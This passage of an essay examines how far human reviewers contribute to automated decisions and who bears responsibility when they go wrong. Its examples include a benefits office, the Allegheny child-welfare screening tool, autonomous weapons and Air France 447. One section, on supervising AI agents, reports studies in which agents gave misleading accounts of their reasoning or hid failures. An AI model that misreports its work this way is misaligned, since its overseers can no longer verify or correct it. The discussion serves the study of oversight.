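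The students, mostly engineering undergraduates, learned after every trial whether they had been right. The employee almost never learns that a refusal was wrong, so she has less chance to judge how much to trust the program or herself.

### The coin-tossing reviewer

Suppose the employee stops reading flagged claims and tosses a coin for each. She clears 150 of the 300 and still refuses 5 unflagged claims, so the office refuses 155 in total. The initial uncertainty is now 0.62 bits, and 0.34 bits remain once the guesser knows the program's output. Her share rises from 0.15 to 0.55, although she has stopped making judgements about flagged claims.

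The formula assigns to the human whatever part of the decision the machine's output doesn't explain, so a reviewer who decides by coin flip gets a large share. The share also doesn't depend on which claims she clears, so an employee who clears 15 mix-ups has the same share as one who clears 15 claims at random. An employee who did the opposite of what the program recommended on every claim would have a share of zero, because anyone who knew the program's output could predict her decisions.

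Douer and Meyer can answer part of this objection, because their ideal shares assume a rational person, and a rational reviewer with useful information would not toss a coin. But this answer does not apply to measured shares, which come from what people actually do.

Their 2023 paper comes closer to a reply, though it was written to assess single events, for which the average share is no use. It adds a score for how reasonable an action was given what the person knew at the time. In their example, a person ignores a system's warning of danger after seeing strong evidence against it. The danger is 72 per cent likely to be real based on the warning alone, 1 per cent based on her own evidence alone, and 8 per cent based on both. She would lose 20 points for missing a real danger, lose 10 for a false alarm, and earn 10 for either correct response. Ignoring the warning is therefore worth 7.6 points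 on average, while heeding it would lose 8.4. Ignoring it gets the top score for reasonableness, even though the danger turns out to be real. By another measure in the paper, 79 per cent of the information behind her decision was her own.

The coin-tosser would often get a low score for reasonableness, since she would approve claims when the evidence pointed clearly to refusal. But the score also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Douer and Meyer give an example of two options so close in value that the worse one is still 78 per cent reasonable. If every payoff were ten times as large, the same choice would be less than 10 per cent reasonable, though the evidence would be the same.

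The score also takes a person's information as given, so an employee who could have opened the wage record but didn't would get the same score as one who had no access to it.

Another approach is to ask whether the reviewer's decisions add useful information. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how much decisions could improve if one knew the human's choices as well as the AI's predictions. A reviewer who tossed a coin would add no value, because the result is unrelated to eligibility, while an employee who corrected real mix-ups would add some. The office could calculate this only if it knew which refusals were right. Successful appeals would reveal some wrong refusals, but not those where the claimant gave up.

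*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compares what a person did with a specific alternative, and discounts the person's responsibility according to how much effort each option takes. This suits the benefits office better than a share of uncertainty does, because it would take into account whether the check the employee skipped needed one click or a whole afternoon.

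### A dairy operator with no share

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full container as empty. The sensors are otherwise so reliable that when one reports an empty container, even an operator who believes it is full should expect it to be empty 99.8 per cent of the time. Going to look takes fifteen minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full container costs 5,040. Flushing every time is far cheaper on average, so the best possible operator's share of the decision is zero.

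The researchers described an accident to five people at the factory. On a busy morning, an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was away on another job. Of the five people interviewed, the control-room operator thought the operator in the accident had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held the operator in the accident fully responsible, and a production worker gave a similar assessment.

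Five answers from one factory can't show how managers in general assign blame. The managers' view was also reasonable, because the calculation includes only two options for the operator, to flush the container or to climb up and look inside. He could have called the supervisor, which would probably have taken less than fifteen minutes. The share may therefore be zero only because the researchers left out this option.

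People also seem to hold humans responsible for acts that a machine proposed. In one study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, which the person did. They judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI, and more to blame. But that person knew he was committing a crime, whereas the dairy operator thought he was cleaning an empty container.

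### Why reviewers follow machines

Following a machine is often sensible, as the dairy example shows. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where she acts on a wrong recommendation. The employee makes an error of commission when she confirms a refusal despite a date of birth that doesn't match. If her screen showed no date of birth, she had nothing to overlook, so her mistake wasn't automation bias.

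Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make automation bias worse. Telling people they will have to justify their decisions seems to reduce it, which is one reason to hold reviewers accountable even if they contribute little. But some people ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. They have found automation bias mostly in tasks where somebody could in principle check the answer, such as diagnosing a fault, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions of how people will behave. The office could check whether a claimant earned certain wages, so automation bias looks like the greater danger in that case.

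In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. One of them, as Mitchell and colleagues put it, is that the more a system can do, the more its operator loses the skills and awareness she needs when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who see a system's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it. Routine also encourages quick, automatic judgement, and people do not easily switch to careful thought mid-task. Several hundred times a day, the benefits office shows the employee the word "ineligible" before she has looked at anything else.

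Reviewers may also follow a machine's advice for some people and not for others. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following algorithmic advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a related finding from Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap in detention between the two groups grew after the state introduced the scores, partly because of these overrides and partly because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Reviewers in such a system do influence the decisions, but their influence makes the results less fair.

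### Call screeners who overrode the score

Reviewers sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, as laws on human oversight intend. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public services. If the score for a child's risk of ending up in care was 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

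For a time, a fault in the database queries fed wrong values into the tool, many of them zeros, and some families got the wrong score. The errors were mostly small, but they let De-Arteaga and colleagues see how experienced staff responded to wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores afterwards and analysed about 11,800 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, though they chose different ones, and the rate for reports that deserved the mandatory mark rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that carried the mark, and 57 per cent of those that carried it only because of the fault.

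The call workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underrated ones, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real signs of risk.

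The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high, which matter more to the benefits office because the typical harm there is flagging someone who did nothing wrong. Staff seemed to correct such scores only in the top range, and even there they investigated more than half of the families mistakenly given the mandatory mark. Some families with inflated scores may also have needed a visit anyway, so a wrong score does not always mean a wrong decision.

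A measure based on uncertainty barely distinguishes these call workers from people tossing coins. Someone who knew only that a report carried the mandatory mark would have 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether staff investigated it, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. But the staff's departures from the tool tended to be in the right direction, which could be seen only from the recalculated scores and the later visits.

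De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the staff did so well, but they suggest some likely reasons. The workers heard the call itself and could look up the family's records in the original database, where the values were correct. They had time to read those records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unknown whether workers who started after the tool arrived would do as well. The employee in the benefits office has the experience but lacks the time and the record.

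### Approving what an agent wants to do

The Allegheny tool gave one score per report, and a worker could compare it with what the caller had said. A person supervising an AI agent, as Mitchell and colleagues describe the job, has to approve step after step of work that she also wants finished. The agent can produce plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. Users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

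Early evidence suggests that even experienced programmers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Much of this evidence comes from interviews and self-reports, so it is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

The call workers had information that did not depend on the tool, whereas much of what a user knows about an agent's work comes from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents gave misleading accounts of their reasoning or concealed failures in their reports. A user who relies on such a report has little independent information to weigh against it. On Douer and Meyer's model, her ideal share of the decision would then be close to zero, however many requests she approves.

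Approval rates would not show how much users contribute. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions and the user refuses 20. She may have approved the other 980 without reading them, or they may all have been sensible. Douer and Meyer's formula could be even more misleading. If the log records only that the agent proposed each action, the machine's output is the same every time and cannot explain which actions went ahead, so the formula gives the user a share of 100 per cent. To get a sensible figure, someone would have to record what the agent proposed and how risky it was. It would be more informative to compare how often she approves harmful actions with how often she approves harmless ones, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with wrong and right scores.

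Overseers who contribute little may also change how they work. Douer and Meyer expect some to lose motivation and others to interfere more than they should, as the students with the hard rectangles did. The university tutors in Faas and colleagues' study found reading the AI assistant's conversations repetitive. The researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose which conversations to read and share what they found with each other. The tutors then found the work more stimulating and felt a sense of community, but still doubted whether their feedback mattered.

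## Responsibility gaps: the argument and its critics

When a reviewer contributes almost nothing to a decision, a claimant who wants to know who is responsible will look to the people who built or bought the software. Some philosophers argue that, with certain machines, those people are not responsible either. In their view, a machine can cause a harm for which somebody ought to be responsible, although nobody is.

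Andreas Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He began with ordinary machines, which come with a manual describing what to expect. An operator who uses the machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. Candles need no manual because everyone knows what they do, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases, whoever had control is responsible.

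Sometimes nobody has control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents.

He thinks the case changes if the vehicle can learn. Suppose it stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with how hard the crossing was, and uses them to choose its route. It falls into a hole anyway. The operator did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. The argument runs as follows:

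- A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
- Some of the things that learning machines do are things that neither their makers nor their operators could have predicted or controlled.
- The machine itself cannot be responsible.
- Therefore, nobody is responsible for those outcomes.

Matthias mostly defends the claim about makers and operators, and assumes that the machine is not responsible. He describes programmers gradually losing control. A programmer who writes ordinary code can explain every line of it. With an expert system, which stores knowledge as written facts and rules, she may not know in what order the program will apply the rules, but she can still read and correct them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules, so she can only test how it behaves. Some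 machines also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so her tests go out of date, and she has to let the machines make mistakes because that is how they improve.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. An executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not answer the question of responsibility, because it guarantees nothing about a particular lift.

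A manufacturer may be to blame for harm done by its machine even if it could not predict what the machine would do. A driver who speeds past a school every morning cannot predict whether she will hit a child, or which one, but people would still blame her, because she knows what kind of harm she is risking. The manufacturer of an unpredictable machine may also know what kind of harm it is risking, and much of the later dispute is about whether that knowledge is enough for blame.

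Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. His argument works less well for liability, which can hold without fault.

### A program with readable rules

The benefits office's program does not learn. It made its mistake because a programmer's rule treats a shared name as enough for a match. Anyone who read the rule and knew that people can share a name could have predicted the wrong refusal. The argument therefore fails in this case, because its claim that makers and users could not foresee the outcome is false. Its other premises, that blame requires knowledge and control and that the program is no more responsible than a pocket calculator, may well be true, but without the claim about foresight they do not show that nobody is responsible.

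Matthias would agree, because he holds that programmers are always responsible for errors in ordinary programs. But his point about manuals suggests that responsibility also depends on what the provider told the office. If the provider said that the program matched records by name alone, the office accepted the consequences when it switched the program on. If the provider promised a check on dates of birth and left it out, the provider is responsible for the mistake.

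But even if somebody could have read the rule, it may be that nobody did. Suppose the programmer followed a specification written by an official who believed that every wage record carried a unique number. The agency that supplied the records had dropped the numbers without knowing who used them. Each of the three may have a fair excuse for a mistake that any one of them could have spotted with the others' information. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that bureaucracies can produce such gaps without any learning software, through the problem of many hands. The office could have closed the gap in this example by asking one person to compare the rules with the data. That remedy would not close the gap Matthias describes, because he thinks prediction is impossible in principle.

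A learning program need not be that unpredictable. If the office bought one whose weights stayed fixed after training, nobody could read a rule about names in it, but the office could run it on a thousand old claims and see how often it mistook one person for another. The office would then know what kind of mistakes to expect, though it could not predict every one. Matthias's argument applies in full only to a program that keeps changing after each decision.

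### The surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the responsibility gap argument to autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, such as the military burden of guarding prisoners, but a human pilot who acted on those reasons would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow asks who should be tried for the attack.

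Programmers would be at fault if they had been careless, but if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who ordered the weapon's use seems a better candidate for responsibility, and armies prefer to hold her responsible. When artillery shells land off target, the officer who gave the order is responsible for the deaths because she accepted that risk. Sparrow thinks the comparison fits the autonomous weapons of his day. But artillery does not choose its targets, and he argues that the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to hold an officer responsible for its choices.

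The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. In Sparrow's view, a machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, and the punishment would have to make it suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would feel we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. An army that built such a machine, he argues, would be sending a new kind of soldier to die, when the purpose of robots was to spare soldiers.

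Sparrow finds a similar problem with child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, partly out of respect for the dead and their relatives. When no one can be held responsible, the army wrongs the people it kills, and if it blames the commanding officer anyway, it may punish her for something she did not control.

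Sparrow's argument is about machines more autonomous than any he knew of, and he says only that the officer's responsibility ends "at some point". A ban would give the relatives of the dead somebody to hold responsible, but it might also lead to more deaths. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, agrees that responsibility must stay with the people who decide when and how to use force. He adds that a commander who rejects a more precise AI system in favour of a familiar human process that is worse at telling targets apart may also have dirty hands.

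### Four gaps and a wish to punish

Matthias and Sparrow write mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people also use the word "responsibility" for other things, and that artificial intelligence can leave a gap in each.

A *culpability gap* exists when something goes wrong that someone should have prevented, but everyone involved has a good excuse. One example is an avoidable automated-car crash that neither the driver nor any of the companies behind the car's software could individually have predicted or prevented.

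In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their own actions to each other. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis. This can happen even if the diagnosis is right and nobody is trying to assign blame.

A *public accountability gap* concerns public bodies' duty to explain themselves to a forum, in Bovens's sense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a government that bases decisions on a private company's software. Caseworkers once had some freedom to decide individual cases, but much of it has passed to programmers and data analysts, whose work is harder for the public to examine.

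An *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm, when people do not recognise their duty to prevent it or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that it is not her job to limit the damage they may do to users' privacy or well-being.

Either of these gaps can exist without the other, since blame and accountability do not always go together. If an official in the benefits office knew about the name rule and approved it anyway, somebody is to blame, but there may still be a public accountability gap if the provider treats the rule as a trade secret and the office cannot show it to a court.

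The philosopher John Danaher (2016) described a related problem, which he called the retribution gap. After a serious harm, people want to see somebody punished, but if a machine caused the harm, there may be nobody who deserves it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a similar worry about military robots as the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. A responsibility gap depends on what people deserve, while a retribution gap also depends on what the public wants. Danaher warned that when nobody deserves punishment, the remaining wish to punish may lead people to look for a scapegoat.

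*Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how victims can make sense of what has happened to them. The claimant who lost his rent money may be angry with the employee, whose name is on the letter. Even if he is told that she could not have known, he still does not know who should hear his complaint.

### Choosing to switch it on

Critics dispute the claim that nobody had control. An officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do can usually still decide whether to launch it. If she knows it might bomb people who are surrendering, she controls whether they face that danger. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this kind of responsibility indirect blame. Someone who was too drunk to control what he did may still be to blame for it, because he could have prevented it by staying sober.

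The philosopher Peter Königs makes a similar argument about engineers. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, quotes him as saying that an engineer can still be responsible when a vehicle acts unpredictably. In his view, anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is to blame. Königs accepts that there may be gaps when nobody was careless, but he is not very worried about them.

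This objection is strongest when applied to people who had a real choice and some idea of the risk. The director who bought the benefits program after seeing its test results had both, but the technician who installed it on her instructions may have had neither.

A defender of the gap can reply that indirect blame covers only the risk taken, not the harm that results. An officer who launches a weapon with a tiny chance of massacring prisoners may be reckless, but recklessness is a lesser charge than massacre, and nobody is blamed for the difference. Whether any blame is left over depends on what the machine did. If a dog bites a child because its owner left the gate open, we blame the owner for the open gate and don't look for someone else to blame for the bite. Sparrow's case seems different because he describes a machine that kills for reasons, as a murderer would. The benefits program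 has no reasons of that kind, so once the people who wrote, bought and tested it have been held responsible for their carelessness, there may be no blame left to assign.

Champagne defends the gap by defining autonomy strictly. He argues that if a robot really makes its own decisions, its makers cannot foresee or limit what it will do. He writes that a robot that spontaneously decided to murder people would do so whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. Huzeyfe Demirtas gives the example of a soldier who takes every reasonable precaution before shooting an arrow that nevertheless kills somebody. Demirtas thinks she is not responsible, and that an AI weapon is no different. Champagne replies that an arrow does something unexpected only when it goes wrong, whereas an autonomous weapon can do so while working as intended. He compares such a weapon instead to the revolver in the film *Who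 Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that may decide to head somewhere else, and asks whether we would give such guns to the police.

We would not give police officers bullets that could make their own decisions, but a police chief who did would be the obvious person to blame for what the bullets decided to do. Champagne himself says that people can refuse to release such machines, and can demand beforehand that those who release them accept the consequences. This comes close to conceding that people control the release. He also says that nobody has yet built robots capable of making their own decisions. His main real-world illustration is Matthias's lifts, but a lift that shortens queues by trial and error does not decide to behave badly. If only strict autonomy produces a responsibility gap, the lifts do not produce one, and neither does any program that a benefits office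 could buy.

### Accidents without a culprit

Harm can happen even when everyone has been careful. Matthias calls the first Mars crash an accident, so he needs a reason to treat the crash of the learning vehicle differently. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. They argue there are no such cases. In some of the supposed examples, people are indirectly to blame. In others, blame is not fitting because the harm was an accident.

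Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault, and society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would similarly accept failures of intelligent machines if the machines reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each person to a minimum, and fail as rarely as the technology allows.

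Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that the comparison is circular. Engineers know what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, whereas lawyers are still arguing about what counts as reasonable care with software whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users. There is therefore no agreed standard for judging whether an office that misidentifies one claimant in ten thousand has been careless.

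This is a good reason to set standards, but it does not show that blame is impossible. Courts can decide after the event that an office was careless, as they have long done with new technology.

Königs holds that gaps exist but need not trouble us much. Champagne thinks this is a contradiction, like saying there has been a calamity but it bothered nobody. He argues that being able to hold people responsible is good, so being unable to do so must be bad. The dispute is partly about what "responsibility gap" means. Gaps are common if the term covers any harm for which nobody is to blame, but many of them are just bad luck. If it covers only harms for which somebody *ought* to be to blame, gaps are a problem by definition, but then Champagne has to show that they occur.

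He also makes a more practical argument: if machines let people escape blame, companies will take less care and more people will get hurt. But a provider that must pay for every wrong refusal, whether or not it was careless, also has good reason to check for shared names. Compensation would therefore deal with much of the worry about incentives, though it will not satisfy a claimant who wants someone to admit a wrong.

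### Answering without having been in control

The argument also assumes that responsibility requires knowledge and control. Daniel Tigard, a philosopher who denies that there is a gap, is among the critics who think the debate has relied on too narrow an idea of responsibility. We can ask a person to answer for something without blaming her for it. A manager who was on holiday when her department lost a claimant's file may have done nothing wrong, but the claimant can still reasonably expect her to find out what happened and tell him.

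Goetze, on the Blog of the APA, compares responsibility for software to parents' responsibility for their children. Parents do not fully control what a child does, and nobody blames them for a broken window as if they had thrown the ball, but we still expect them to apologise, explain and help put things right. Goetze argues that developers, and the staff of organisations that use their software, are similarly connected to the software through their work. They should therefore apologise for its mistakes and correct them, and replace it if nobody can explain its decisions. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes a more formal arrangement, in which a person accepts responsibility for a machine's future acts as a condition of holding a prestigious office.

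Control matters less on such views, but knowledge still matters. The manager back from holiday can read the file log and talk to her staff. An official whose learning program has refused a claim may have no such record to consult. In that case she can apologise and pay, but she cannot give the claimant an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's doctor is in the same position. Relaxing the requirement of control therefore makes it easier to identify who should answer for a decision, but it does not ensure that this person can explain it.

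The disagreement may go back to an older one about what responsibility is. On one view, it is right to resent or punish a person only if she first meets certain conditions. On another, which draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, practices such as resentment and forgiveness come first, and being responsible means being a proper participant in them. *Responsibility gaps and technology* treats the debate as a question about which comes first, and locates the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in any advanced technology. Gaps are easier to believe in if the conditions come first, because it is then possible that nobody meets them. If the practices come first, people may be able to adapt them to new machines, as they did when they began to hold companies to account.

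### The office as the one to blame

Sparrow considers the programmer, the officer and the machine, but leaves out the army. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it already spreads responsibility among people at different levels. Other philosophers go further and hold that an organisation can be responsible in its own right.

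One argument in this debate starts from group decisions that no member supports. Suppose three managers must decide whether to renew an office's automated benefits program. The policy is to renew if a majority agrees on each of three points: the program is accurate, staff can check its results, and it is lawful. One manager doubts that it is accurate, another doubts that staff can check it, and the third doubts that it is lawful. Each point passes two to one, so the office renews the program, although all three managers think it should not.

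According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, Philip Pettit and Christian List conclude that an organisation's agency is not reducible to that of its members, because it can decide something that none of them directly supports. David Copp adds that if an organisation does something wrong and each member has an excuse, the organisation must be to blame, because it would be implausible that nobody is.

Copp's argument assumes that somebody must be to blame, which anyone who accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault would deny. Similar reasoning would also make the weapon responsible in Sparrow's case, unless Copp can identify a relevant difference between an organisation and a machine.

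A benefits office plausibly differs from its program in this respect. On the account that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use, a moral agent must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The office can do this through its staff and procedures. If a claimant complains that he cannot pay his rent, a member of staff can understand this and get the rule changed. The program receives names and sums of money, and would make the same match whatever he said.

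One problem with this view is that an office that ignored every complaint might seem less responsible than one that listened, because it would be worse at responding to moral reasons. The best reply is that the office could have set up a way to hear complaints and chose not to, so it is indirectly to blame, like the drunk.

Sparrow's claim that only beings that can suffer can be responsible would also exclude organisations. An office cannot suffer, and a fine paid out of public money may hurt claimants more than anyone who made the decision. Anyone who blames the office therefore has to reject Sparrow's claim. This seems reasonable, because people do blame companies and governments, and expect them to apologise and change. Sparrow would then need a different argument for excluding machines, perhaps the one about moral reasons.

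If organisations can be responsible, the wrong refusal leaves no gap in blame, because the claimant can blame the office even if the programmer, the official and the employee all have excuses. A retribution gap might remain, since the claimant may want to see a person punished.

### A gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that philosophers have been distracted by the search for someone to blame and have neglected a more practical problem, which they call a control gap. A control gap exists when an agent has the power to bring something about but lacks the ability to respond to moral reasons that should come with that power. The benefits program can stop a man's rent money but cannot take into account that he will be evicted, and an employee with forty seconds cannot do so for it.

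The office has a control gap from the day it switches the program on, even if no one has yet been wrongly refused. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that there is a duty to close such gaps, at least until the risk is morally acceptable. They suggest doing this by making the artificial agent a moral agent, keeping it under meaningful human control, engineering it to be safer, or controlling it socially. For the benefits office, a better matching rule might do more to close the gap than a second reviewer.

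Shifting the focus from blame to control gaps is useful because an office can look for control gaps before anyone gets hurt, whereas questions of blame usually come up afterwards. Those questions remain, because somebody must have the duty to close each gap. If the office neglects a gap it knew about, the claimant can ask who was supposed to close it, and the people who decided to do nothing are open to indirect blame.

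*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further and calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective. It proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating problems of knowledge from problems of control would help the benefits office, which may not know who wrote the name rule and may also have nobody able to stop a bad refusal. Better records would identify the rule's author, but they would not give anyone the power to stop a refusal.

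### Can a reviewer fill the gap?

An organisation worried about responsibility gaps may appoint a reviewer so that somebody is responsible. Matthias considered this for a program that checks tissue samples for lung cancer. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program exists for places where there is no expert. If every machine could have an expert to control it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. He adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do, such as a navigation computer in a car, or one that works too fast, such as software controlling sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

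He overstates the point. The call workers in Allegheny County had their own information about each family and caught some of the tool's mistakes, but the tool may still have been useful to them. An expert who could do the work herself may want a program to do the easy part. The point does hold for a reviewer whose only information comes from the program.

Sparrow describes a fighter pilot looking at a display on which a computer has turned radar signals into moving icons, each marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision on whether to fire, but he has no time to check whether the computer has marked an icon correctly. Sparrow doubts that we can hold him responsible if the computer is wrong. An employee in a benefits office who sees only a name, a sum and the word "ineligible" is not much better informed than the pilot.

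Suppose the office replaces its old program with one that keeps learning, and the new program refuses a claim for a reason that nobody could have predicted. If the employee reviewing the claim can open the records, has time to read them and is free to overturn the refusal, she can control the outcome without predicting the program, because she only needs to see that the claimant qualifies. If she carelessly confirms the refusal, she can be blamed for it. She fills the responsibility gap because she meets the conditions that the programmer did not.

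Without the records and the time, the overseer is in the programmer's position. Blaming her would be unfair in the way that Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the officer. She has a better excuse than the officer, who at least chose to launch the weapon, because in her office the director chose to use the system.

Even then, a reviewer might narrow some of the other gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. She could tell the claimant what she saw on her screen, and she might report that the program had begun to refuse an unusual number of people, but she could not explain to a court how the program works. Appointing her might even widen the gap in active responsibility. The director may test the program less carefully because she expects the reviewer to catch its mistakes, while the reviewer may assume that the office would not have bought a program that made many.

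## Blame that falls on the person nearest the machine

When an office cannot say who is to blame for a wrong refusal, there is still an employee whose staff number is on the file. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people in this position often take the blame for failures they had little control over. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash and absorbs the force to protect the driver. Elish calls people moral crumple zones when they absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an automated system's failure. This protects the technology instead of a human, because people who blame the operator can go on thinking that the machine is sound. Elish adds that this can happen by accident or by design.

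### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

The operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them, made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but wrote near the start of its report that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

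Elish looks at what other people had done before the operators acted. A pipe had been clogging for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. They had also told workers to test the valves and record the tests in a way that saved time and money. Two days before the accident, somebody left a valve closed that should have been open, and nothing in the control room showed its position.

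Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot shut off and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the plane's warnings made this hard to recognize. The plane's angle to the oncoming air became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The pilots also couldn't feel each other's movements through the controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

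French investigators listed several causes, including the plane's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, but American news headlines focused on the pilots. A typical CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish's most useful argument is that the way regulators certify autopilots shifts blame to the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if the pilot has a specified amount of time to take over when it disengages. The autopilot on Flight 447 met that standard. The failure was in the handover between the autopilot and the crew, which certification does not cover. Once investigators had found that the autopilot worked correctly, the pilot was the only part of the system they could still fault. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible"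 for the aircraft, and they have not changed as computers have taken over more of the flying.

The pilots of Flight 447 had the information and time to recover, as Elish accepts, so they fit her definition less well than the operators at Three Mile Island. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her evidence is a close reading of a few famous accidents and news coverage of them, which can show how blame moves towards an operator but not how often it does.

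Blame does not always fall on the person nearest the machine. After the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed its patients, a New York Times headline attributed the error to "Computer Mistake". Elish gives two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not have known that anything was wrong, except from patients who said they felt pain. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a widely reported accident, before anyone has studied the machine. If so, the employee in the benefits office has less to fear from newspapers than from her own manager, because wrong refusals come to light slowly and are not caught on film.

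### Missing, misplaced and deserved blame

In a moral crumple zone, people blame the wrong person, or blame someone too much, whereas a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame. Elish connects the two by suggesting that operators tend to absorb responsibility when nobody else has clearly taken it. But people can misplace blame even when there is no gap. If the director of the benefits office had read and ignored a memo warning that the program mixed up people with the same name, she would plainly be to blame, and a newspaper might still blame the employee.

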